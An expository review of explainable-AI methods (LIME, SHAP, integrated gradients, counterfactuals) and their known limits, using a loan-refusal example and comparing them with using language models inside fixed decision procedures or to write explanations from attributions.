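# Explaining AI decisions with language models in fixed analytical procedures, compared with traditional explainable-AI methods

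## What counts as explaining an AI decision?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who build them, use them or live with the results. Most XAI methods examine a finished system after it has produced an answer and identify which parts of the input mattered. In a newer approach, a language model fills in the steps of an established decision method, such as a table of options scored against weighted criteria, and the completed steps are kept as the explanation. Whether they explain the decision depends on what "explaining" means, and researchers have defined it in several ways.

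The abbreviation XAI dates from 2016, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, called for work on AI systems that people could understand and trust, according to *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026). The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) gives practical reasons for explaining AI decisions: developers may otherwise miss bias, somebody must answer for harmful decisions, and some models score well in testing because they have picked up an accidental pattern in their data.

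A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters. A training program adjusts these numbers over a huge collection of text until the network becomes good at predicting what comes next. Language models have billions of parameters, and developers train them further to follow instructions, as Bilal, Ebert and Lin (2025) describe in *LLMs for Explainable AI*. When a user types a request, the software runs the network repeatedly, adding a word or part of a word each time. The same process produces a summary, a score from 1 to 10, and the sentence that gives a reason for the score.

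### Three things to explain about one refused loan

Tajouri and colleagues use the example of a bank that decides on loans with a model trained on past borrowers. The model uses an applicant's income, employment, debts and credit history to estimate the probability that the applicant will fail to repay. The bank refuses the loan if this probability is above a certain threshold. For an applicant with an income of 900 euros a month, a steady job and two recent defaults, the model returns 0.8. The threshold is 0.6, so the bank refuses the loan.

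Someone who asks why a model made a decision may be asking about the computation inside it. In a neural network, this is a long chain of multiplications and additions that turns a handful of inputs into a score such as 0.8. An engineer could print out every step, but hardly anyone could read the printout, and it wouldn't include a statement that the income was too low. Still, a developer looking for a fault, or an auditor who suspects that the model uses information it should not, needs to know about this computation, and no other kind of explanation is enough.

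The bank's procedure for reaching its decision is separate from the model's calculation. An employee typed in the application form, the software ran the model, a rule compared 0.8 with 0.6, and a manager signed the letter. A complete log of these steps doesn't show why the model produced 0.8, but it may still explain the decision. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a person will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, so if people mistype one entry in a hundred, more than half of all forms will contain an error. If the loan applicant earns 1,900 euros but the employee typed 900, the log explains the refusal, which even a perfect account of the network's arithmetic would not do.

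The bank might also justify the refusal by writing that its credit policy keeps people from taking on instalments they cannot safely pay, and that it follows regulatory guidelines in setting the limit. Tajouri and colleagues call this a justification because it offers reasons the applicant could find acceptable, whether or not those reasons played any part in the decision. They reserve the word "explanation" for an account of what actually happened in the decision process. A justification may appeal to a norm that nobody had in mind when designing the system, so long as the outcome conforms to it. It may also conceal the real reason. In their example, an employer's software rejects every candidate from outside an affluent neighbourhood. The employer speaks of supporting the local economy, but the address requirement serves to keep out poorer or more ethnically diverse applicants.

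All three can differ for the same loan. Suppose the bank had also given the network applicants' addresses, and the network had learned to raise the risk score for certain postcodes. The log would still be complete and correct. The policy on affordable instalments would still be reasonable, and perhaps this applicant could not afford the loan. But the postcode would have pushed the score over the threshold.

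The right kind of explanation also depends on who is asking. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, define an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for some audience and for some purpose. They call a model explainable if such a representation can be accurate, understandable to that audience and fit for that purpose. A developer may want the network's error rates for applicants under thirty. The applicant may find it more useful to learn that another 100 euros of monthly income would have secured the loan. Whether that is true does not depend on whether the bank's limit is fair.

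### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

The bank could have avoided part of the trouble by choosing a simpler model. An inherently interpretable model is one whose working a person can follow directly, without a second tool to explain it. Tajouri and colleagues give a formula of this kind for the loan:

score = 0.5 × recent defaults − 0.2 × income − 0.3 × credit history

With the inputs on comparable scales, anyone can see how much defaults raise the score and how much income and a good credit history lower it. The bank can show the applicant the same formula it used to make the decision, which Rudin considers the decisive advantage. The opposite of such a formula is a black box, which Rudin defines as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or closed to outsiders because a company owns it.

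Post-hoc explanations of black-box models come from a separate method, applied after the model has produced its output. The best-known methods, SHAP and LIME, produce attributions, which are numbers showing how much each input feature contributed to the output. A post-hoc explanation can also be a picture, a similar past case or a paragraph of prose. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) also counts people's spoken accounts of their own decisions as post-hoc explanations, because the process by which humans decide may differ from the process by which they explain.

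It is easier to call a model interpretable than to show that it is. Lipton argues that a linear formula with thousands of terms, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Mumuni and Mumuni discuss another difficulty: when two inputs move together, as income and credit history may, the weights in a linear formula no longer show what each input contributes. Merry and colleagues therefore propose a test that splits the model into parts and requires a claim about what each part does, with evidence for that claim. The test requires the same for how the parts combine, because knowing that one part computes a risk from age and another a risk from blood pressure does not show whether the model adds or multiplies the two. A model that passes is explainable, though it may still be wrong about the world.

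The usual reason for accepting a black box, at a bank or elsewhere, is accuracy. Mumuni and Mumuni describe a general trade-off in which more accurate families of models are harder to interpret, at least on complex tasks. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary, and has a good case for tabular data with meaningful features. For example, a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS. The argument is weaker for free text, such as a funding proposal or a description of a dispute. People now use language models on this kind of material, which no short formula can process.

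### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two ways an explanation can fail. It can lack plausibility, the degree to which it convinces a human reader, or faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what actually produced the output. Earlier authors had used both terms, but many had conflated them, which Jacovi and Goldberg thought dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's own reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no cue to doubt it.

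An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. Lipton describes a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia that gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. "Lower risk, because of the asthma" is a faithful account of that model, but any doctor would find it absurd. The pattern was in the data because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. The implausible explanation was valuable because it exposed a model that would have given vulnerable patients lower priority for treatment, a fault that a more plausible explanation would have hidden.

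An explanation can help people do better work without being faithful to how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg construct a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their performance improves, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system arrived at any answer. Human ratings cannot measure faithfulness either, because a person who could see whether an explanation matched the model's working would not have needed the explanation.

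Matching a model's outputs is not enough to explain its decisions either. Rudin describes a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history but not race. Because race correlates with both inputs in the data, a second model based on race could reproduce most of the predictions, but it would wrongly attribute them to a feature the first model does not use.

Language models widen the gap between the two properties because they are so good at writing plausible prose. When asked for its reasons, a language model generates more text by the same process that generated its answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that the model has no access to the internal process behind its answer when it does this. They also argue that developers have optimised it for coherent and helpful responses, which people readily mistake for insight. They cite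 two studies from 2026 in which people often found such explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

These explanations can still be useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one set of models predicted how other models would behave, with and without those models' own explanations. For the best-performing models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But one model explained its choice in a traffic dilemma, then acted against that explanation when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. Faithfulness evidently comes in degrees, which is how Jacovi and Goldberg had wanted people to treat it; they called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". Measuring the degree is hard because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers rely on indirect tests whose results differ across tasks and models, and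 the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the problem as open.

### Verifiability

Even a faithful explanation reaches the loan applicant from the bank, which has an interest in how it reads. Verifiability is the extent to which an outsider can confirm an explanation without trusting the system or the people who run it. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) apply the idea to AI developers' claims in general. They call a claim verifiable if it is falsifiable and people can use evidence and arguments to assess whether it is true. They compare this to air travel, where passengers rely on laws, institutions and technical checks rather than on the manufacturer's advertised concern for safety.

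In the loan case, the applicant can confirm that 0.8 is more than 0.6 and that the form shows the right income. The applicant cannot tell whether the network returned 0.8, or whether the bank produced its list of contributing factors by honestly running a sound method. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) explains that this matters because the company controls both the model and the explanation method, and because researchers had already shown that people can manipulate common explanation tools to produce whatever account looks best. Publishing the whole model would be one remedy, but few companies would want to do so.

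Verifiability and faithfulness do not guarantee each other. The bank's explanation could be entirely faithful but impossible to confirm from outside. Its letter could also leave out the postcode even if every figure in it checked out.

### Jansen and Pehlke's proposal

In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes*, Jansen and Pehlke (2025) argue that many attribution and similar methods describe "what influenced a model's decision, but not how the reasoning process unfolded", and do so in terms that mostly experts can follow. They leave the language model opaque and use it inside an analytical procedure, a method of decision or analysis whose steps and arithmetic people have fixed in advance. In the simplest case, the model proposes options and criteria, weights each criterion and scores each option, and ordinary code then adds up the results. The stored options, criteria,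 weights, scores and calculations form a decision record, which serves as the explanation. Of the three things one might explain about a refused loan, this record explains the procedure. Jansen and Pehlke call the line between the model's hidden computation and the procedure above it the explainability barrier, and they want to move as much of the work as possible above it. They accept that what lies below stays hidden, and in a companion paper, *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI*, Pehlke and Jansen (2025) write that they do not aim to make the model's internal computations transparent.

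If the loan application went through such a procedure, the applicant would receive a table that scores "refuse", "approve" and "approve a smaller sum" on affordability, repayment record and any other criteria the model came up with. Did those scores lead to the refusal, or did the model's hidden computation determine the refusal first and then produce scores to fit? If the model writes that the repayment record merits 3 out of 10 because of two defaults, did the defaults produce the 3? Would the model give the same application a 3 again tomorrow? Would experienced loan officers have reached the same conclusion? What could the applicant or a regulator do with the table that they could not do with a list of attributions?

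## How do traditional methods explain a decision, and what are their known faults?

A bank can learn a lot about why a neural network refused an application without tracing the network's calculations. It can change an entry on the application, run the network again and see how the score changes. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all use this idea. Integrated gradients, the other widely used method, uses the network's derivatives, so it needs access to the network's internals. All four methods explain a single output, but they answer different questions about it, and many of their faults come from readers mistaking the answer to one question for the answer to another.

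### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates a complicated model with a simple formula that holds only for cases close to the one in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tried it on a model that sorts messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". To explain the label on one message, the LIME software goes through these steps:

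1. It lists the words in the message.
2. It makes thousands of copies of the message, each with some words missing at random.
3. It runs the model on every copy and stores the probability that comes back.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which shrinks quickly as the copy grows less like the original.
5. It picks a small number of words, such as ten, and fits a linear formula that predicts the stored probabilities from the presence or absence of those words.

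The coefficients of this formula are the explanation. A large positive coefficient means that similar messages tended to get a higher probability when they contained the word.

The model in this example labelled 94% of the test messages correctly, but that figure didn't show which words it relied on. In one explanation, the words that mattered included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

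Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits. If the model's behaviour changes sharply among very similar cases, there may be no linear formula that describes it faithfully. The pieces the software removes may also be the wrong ones. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", blanking out parts of the picture will not reveal that the overall colour was responsible.

### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treat the input features as the players. The winnings are the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output. The attribution of feature i is

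φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. v(S) is the model's expected output for someone when we know only the features in S, so the second bracket is the change in expected output when we also learn i. The fraction weights these changes so that the result is their average over every order in which we could learn the features.

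Take a loan score where higher is better. Feature A is the applicant's high income and feature B is an existing mortgage. The score is 50 with nothing known, 70 with only A known, 40 with only B known and 80 with both. There are two possible orders:

| Order | Change from A | Change from B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 70 − 50 = +20 | 80 − 70 = +10 |
| B first, then A | 80 − 40 = +40 | 40 − 50 = −10 |
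| Average (SHAP value) | +30 | 0 |

The two values add up to 30, the difference between 50 and 80. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that, among methods that assign one number per feature and add them up, only Shapley values have local accuracy and two other reasonable properties. One is that a missing feature gets zero, and the other is that a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

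But B has a value of zero, although the mortgage lowers the score by ten points when the applicant's income is unknown and raises it by ten when the income is high. It may help in the second case because it shows that the person can keep up payments. The two features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. If their separate effects of +20 and −10 added up, the score with both features would be 60, but it is 80. SHAP's list of attributions has no entry for the pair, so SHAP splits the extra 20 points equally, giving A 20 + 10 = 30 and B −10 + 10 = 0.

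A second model ignores mortgages and returns 50, 80, 50 and 80 in the same four situations. Like the first model, it gives A a value of 30 and B a value of 0, so the applicant would receive the same explanation from both. But if the bank lends at 75 or above, the mortgage decides the outcome under the first model, where the score without it is 70, and has no effect under the second.

With real models, the software usually tests only a sample of the feature sets, because seven features form 128 sets but twenty form more than a million. Most models also cannot run with an entry missing, so to represent an unknown feature, the software commonly fills in values from other people's records, as if the features were independent of each other. It may then combine an income of 900 euros a month with a surgeon's mortgage, and the model's output for this unlikely combination becomes part of the explanation.

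### Integrated gradients

The gradient of a network's output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes very slightly. It can miss an input that contributed to the output. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the score would be 0 if the input were 0.

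Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by choosing a baseline, such as a completely black image, and following a straight line from there to the real input. Their method adds up the gradients along the way:

attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the real input, x′ is the baseline, F is the network and α is the share of the distance covered so far. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the score. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the real input and the baseline. The calculation takes between 20 and 300 gradient steps.

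The attributions depend heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, a black pixel gets an attribution of zero however the network uses it, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method in its family that gives equal attributions to inputs with identical roles. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, strengthened the case for the method with four sets of conditions, each of which it alone satisfies within a class of attribution methods. SHAP also has a uniqueness proof, based on different conditions. Such proofs establish which method follows from a set of requirements, but that method may not give a loan applicant the explanation they need.

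### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 a year who learns that the bank would have granted the loan at £45,000. The applicant does not need to know anything about how the model works.

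To find such a change, a program looks for an altered input x′ that makes the following sum small:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part measures how far the model's output f(x′) is from the desired output y′, and the second measures how far the altered input is from the real one. The program raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′. For the distance d, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data and adding up the results, which favours changing only a few features.

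One test of counterfactual explanations used a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. A distance measure that ignored the different scales of the features gave absurd results, including an earlier grade average of −1.6. When race was restricted to its two permitted values, every counterfactual for a Black student included a change of race to white, which showed that the network depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the network ignores race, because it describes only one way to reach a different outcome, and race may matter in others.

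A bank could likewise tell an applicant to earn £15,000 more when paying off a small debt would have been enough. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several different counterfactuals.

### Disagreement between methods

Data scientists often apply more than one explanation method to the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had seen them give conflicting explanations. One had received two explanations of the same loan refusal. A past bankruptcy counted towards refusal in the first and towards approval in the second.

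Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement with six methods: LIME, a sampling version of SHAP, integrated gradients and three other gradient methods. On a neural network trained on seven features from the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The disagreement was worse for a model that sorted news texts by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words had the same rank in both explanations. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when the features were whole regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of only 0.001 when the features were single pixels.

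Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a score that equals the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients credits the whole score to the first input, because it is the smaller one at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the actual inputs. A Shapley calculation credits half to each input, because neither can raise the score while the other is still at zero. They concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

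Users seldom have a reason for choosing one explanation over another. In a separate survey by Krishna and colleagues, 14 people said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven settled them by a personal rule, such as using their favourite method, and five had no way of settling them. Only two proposed to measure which explanation was more faithful. The paper reports that 86% had no principled approach, but that is 12 of the 14 people, too few to estimate how common the problem is in the profession.

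LIME and sampled versions of SHAP depend on random draws, so repeated runs of the same method may explain the same decision differently. In *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics*, Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) generated ten explanations for each case in records from a factory, a hospital and a lender's loan process. They found that SHAP was significantly more stable than LIME.

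### Saliency maps that barely depend on the model

A saliency map shows an attribution for an image by highlighting the important pixels. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that the map should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after.

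The maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, showed no change even when the whole network was random. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomised, but the pattern of positive and negative values lost any relation to the original almost at once. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the labels. Some of the resulting maps still looked sensible. The methods that failed produced maps much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model.

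Rudin also points out that these maps show where the relevant pixels are but not what the network does with them. For one photograph of a dog, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the result of the randomisation test depends on the task and the data. Guided backpropagation also passed when the test used purpose-built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. A method's pass or failure therefore applies only to the kind of task tested. Researchers still use the test, and in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), the maps of an image model designed for interpretability changed greatly after randomisation, as the test requires.

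### What an attribution cannot tell the user

The two loan models with identical SHAP values are an example of a general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), which studies methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

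The attribution for income does not by itself show whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower this applicant's score. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for reasonably flexible models such as neural networks, there are always two models that give income the same attribution, one in which the score would rise and one in which it would fall. This is possible because the attribution compares the applicant with a baseline, such as the other people in the data. Changing how the model treats people who earn 3,000 euros a month can therefore change the attribution without changing how the model behaves near the applicant's income of about 900 euros.

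The theorem puts this in terms of errors. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour that is there, and specificity is the probability of correctly reporting that it is absent, each for the least favourable model. For any rule that relies on the attribution alone,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

and a coin flip does equally well. Neither a positive attribution nor a zero one supports the conclusions people usually draw from it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose authors took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Feature B shows why that inference is unsafe.

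A theorem about the least favourable model may have little bearing on ordinary ones, so they also ran experiments on eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They trained ten networks on each dataset and tested whether the explanation methods could be used to judge if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images no method was clearly better than chance. Both tests concerned small changes around one case, whereas SHAP compares the case with a whole population. The results are therefore stronger evidence against using SHAP to advise an applicant on what to change than against using it to summarise how the applicant differs from the average.

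*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds an impossibility result for much simpler functions, in which a single group of correlated features is enough to make ordinary attributions fail. It also has a positive result for attributions to groups of features.

To answer the applicant's question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with changed input values. In one of their examples, with ten features and a model whose output cannot change abruptly, about 20,000 runs detect more than 90% of real sensitivities with no false positives. That many runs take little computation for a loan model but a considerable amount for a large language model.

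People who control a model or its explanation tool can also manipulate the attributions.

### Recent evidence and language models

The mathematical limits remain as models improve because they apply to any sufficiently flexible model. In their 2025 survey, Mumuni and Mumuni still warn that post-hoc explanations may not reflect the true reasons for a prediction.

Traditional methods are harder to apply to language models. A language model's output is text, so someone must first choose a number to explain, such as the probability that the next word is "refuse". The features are then the words of the prompt, which may number in the thousands, and each altered prompt requires another run of the model. Krishna and colleagues found more disagreement between explanation methods on text than on tabular data, and suspected that disagreement grows with the number of features. Their text model was much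 smaller than a modern language model, so their finding raises a concern about modern models but doesn't confirm it.

Attribution methods also have difficulty when a language model works as an agent, taking many steps and using other software. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on an ordinary classification task and on two sets of agent tasks, one of them about airline customer service. On the classification task, the methods ranked the features consistently, with a rank correlation of 0.86. On the agent tasks, they could show which kinds of behaviour were associated with success overall, but could not reliably identify what went wrong in a particular run.

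Logs of the agents' steps worked better for finding where a run failed. A second language model, which was not given the run's outcome, read each log and marked which rules of good conduct the agent had broken. Losing track of the current state of the task was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. This result does not settle whether word-level attributions are faithful for a single answer. Nor do the stable rankings, since a method can produce the same wrong ranking every time. The diagnosis from the logs also depends on how accurately the second model read them.

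### Testing attributions against the model

An advantage of attributions is that researchers can check them against the model, and much of the evidence against them could only have come from such checks. A SHAP value is calculated from the model's outputs by a fixed formula, so anyone who can run the model can recompute the value, change the feature and see what happens. Adebayo and colleagues could discredit Guided Backpropagation for certain uses because its maps are supposed to depend on the network, and this can be tested.

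Some methods do well in such tests. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple models that used at most ten words for any one text, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. Velmurugan and colleagues caution that success on a simple model does not guarantee success on a complex one. They therefore tested explanations of a complex model directly, by altering the features that the explanations ranked highest and measuring how much the prediction changed.

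Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out early on that these tests can mislead. If an altered image looks unlike anything in the training data, the output may drop because the image is strange, not because the altered pixels mattered. They found no experiment that fully separated the effects of a bad attribution from those of a badly behaved model or an unnatural input, so they turned to mathematical conditions instead. Testing also requires access to the model, which a refused applicant usually lacks.

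### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin's answer to all these faults is to use models that people can read directly for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining black boxes. She argues that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in places. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell which ones. Explaining a black box also means there are two models to examine when something goes wrong, instead of one.

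Rudin adds a practical argument from a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid. On a fixed dataset, the competing algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models' results, finding errors in the data and correcting them. A readable model also lets people account for factors it leaves out. The COMPAS risk score does not include how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this. With a transparent formula, they could see the omission and allow for it.

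*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates a rule that Rudin proposed to go with the argument: nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. The bank would have to prove this, and would probably fail for a loan model with a dozen meaningful features.

The claim that explanations must be wrong applies best to those that imitate the model, such as LIME's linear formula. A counterfactual instead reports one fact about the model, and that fact can be entirely correct. An exactly calculated SHAP value is also correct, as an average over feature orders. Both are incomplete, however, and the danger is in treating them as full explanations. Rudin's advice avoids that danger wherever a readable model performs well enough.

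### Are attributions too technical?

Jansen and Pehlke object that mostly experts can follow post-hoc explanations. For many attributions, the problem lies in how they are presented. "High income: +30" is not hard to read, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest short lists of weighted features for lay readers. Thousands of pixel values are much harder to read, but software can group them into regions, and a language model can turn a table of SHAP values into sentences. The objection hardly applies to counterfactuals, which are post-hoc explanations in everyday language.

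Better wording cannot fix the zero for feature B, however, because the method reduces each feature's role to one number and leaves out the interactions and the comparison on which that number depends. "Your mortgage made no difference" is clear but false under the first loan model. An accurate sentence would have to say that, compared with other people in the data, the mortgage's effects cancel out when averaged over the orders in which one might learn the facts about the applicant, which few applicants want to know. Wachter and colleagues doubted that laypeople could use local approximations, since nobody had worked out how to convey their limitations. Expertise does not remove the difficulty either, as the people who told Krishna and colleagues that they could not resolve disagreements were already using these methods in their work.

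## Can a language model explain a decision by putting attributions into words?

If SHAP values are too technical for a bank's customers, the bank can use a language model to explain them in a letter. The loan model still makes the decision and SHAP still calculates what each feature contributed, while the language model only writes the explanation the applicant reads.

*Enhancing ML Model Interpretability* (Bokstaller, Altheimer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind for rechargeable batteries. One model estimates how far a battery has degraded, SHAP shows which features raised or lowered the estimate, and a chatbot puts this into words and answers questions. In a survey, 61 people rated the chatbot's explanation as clearer and easier to interpret than a SHAP plot, though the advantage was smaller among people with more experience of AI. Everyone saw the plot first and the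 finished chatbot last, so practice may have raised the chatbot's ratings. The survey didn't test whether the explanations were correct, and the developers noticed that the chatbot sometimes made things up.

### Copying a ranking and guessing one

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, tested how well language models can reproduce an attribution and how well they do without one. They used 39,239 loans from the US lender LendingClub, each with 24 features, and trained two models to predict default. Logistic regression adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. XGBoost combines many small decision trees, so it can represent interactions between features. For each loan, Geng and colleagues ranked the features by their contribution to the prediction, which they calculated by multiplying each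 coefficient by the borrower's value for logistic regression and by using SHAP for XGBoost.

They then gave 500 of the loans, half of which the model had classified wrongly, to GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one test, the prompt contained the ranking and told the language model to copy it. With 500 loans, two credit models and three language models, this produced 3,000 outputs, and all but one were exactly right. In the exception, Claude wrote "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Months" instead of "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years".

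A line of ordinary code could have done this task without errors. The output was a list of feature names, with no sentences, values or directions, so a language model could not write that a good income had counted against someone. The result shows that these models can copy a ranking unchanged when told to, but not that they would keep it unchanged while writing a letter. Geng and colleagues suggest a harder test, in which the language model is given the borrower's data and a deliberately shuffled ranking to see whether it follows the ranking or overrides it.

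In the other test, the prompt included the borrower's data, the predicted probability of default and the type of credit model, but not the ranking. The language model had to name the four features that had most likely contributed. The score is the share of those four that were also in the reference top four. Picking four of the 24 features at random would give an average score of 4/24, or about 0.17.

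| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Random choice | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Without examples, the scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.23, and three of the six were below chance. For logistic regression, Claude named none of the four right features for 381 of the 500 loans, whereas random picks would miss all four for about 228. A result so far below chance means Claude was consistently choosing features that mattered little to this formula.

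Geng and colleagues infer that the language models relied on general knowledge about credit. The prompt gave them little else to use, since it contained neither the coefficients nor the trees. Two banks' models could give the same borrower the same probability for different reasons, and the language model could not distinguish them. For one borrower, the logistic regression gave more weight to the borrower's region (8th of 24) than to the debt-to-income ratio (11th). A letter citing debt as the reason would sound more sensible than one citing the region, but it would describe the formula less accurately.

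The two examples were the loans with the highest and lowest predicted risk, along with their correct top four features. They raised the scores to between 0.18 and 0.52. The gain was larger for logistic regression, whose coefficients are the same for every borrower, so one example gives information about all the others. Even at the best score, only about two of the four features were right. However, the scoring was strict, giving no points for "Loan Grade" when the reference had "Loan Sub Grade", although the two are nearly the same. Newer language models may guess better, but they cannot read coefficients that are not in the prompt. To find out what the credit model did, they would have to run it on altered inputs, as SHAP does.

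The two tests show whether a language model has translated the attribution or invented an explanation by adding claims that can't be traced back to it. The added claims usually come from what is commonly true of loans. The same fluent paragraph can result either way, so an applicant who sees only the paragraph can't tell whether the explanation was invented.

### Errors in written narratives

A language model may still make things up when it is given the attributions. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured this for free-text explanations. They calculated SHAP values for 400 unfavourable predictions about loan applicants, employees, school students and law school applicants. Five language models received each person's data, the three most important features and their SHAP values, and wrote an explanation addressed to that person. Another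 language model extracted the claims from each text for comparison with the SHAP table. In a manual check of 100 texts, 94 of the extractions were fully correct.

The most frequent serious error was a wrong sign, where the text described a feature as harmful when it had helped, or the reverse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 98.6% of the signs right and GPT-4.1 got 94.4%, while the two small models, Ministral 14B and GPT-4o mini, got only 76.2% and 71.2%. Each text covered three features, so even at 94.4% accuracy, about one text in six would contain at least one wrong sign if the errors were independent.

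In 86% of the sign errors, the text presented a favourable feature as a reason for the bad outcome. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods". In the employment data, for instance, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases and explained that more experience goes with stability and commitment. The model stated the kind of general belief that Geng and colleagues could only infer, and followed it instead of a number in the prompt.

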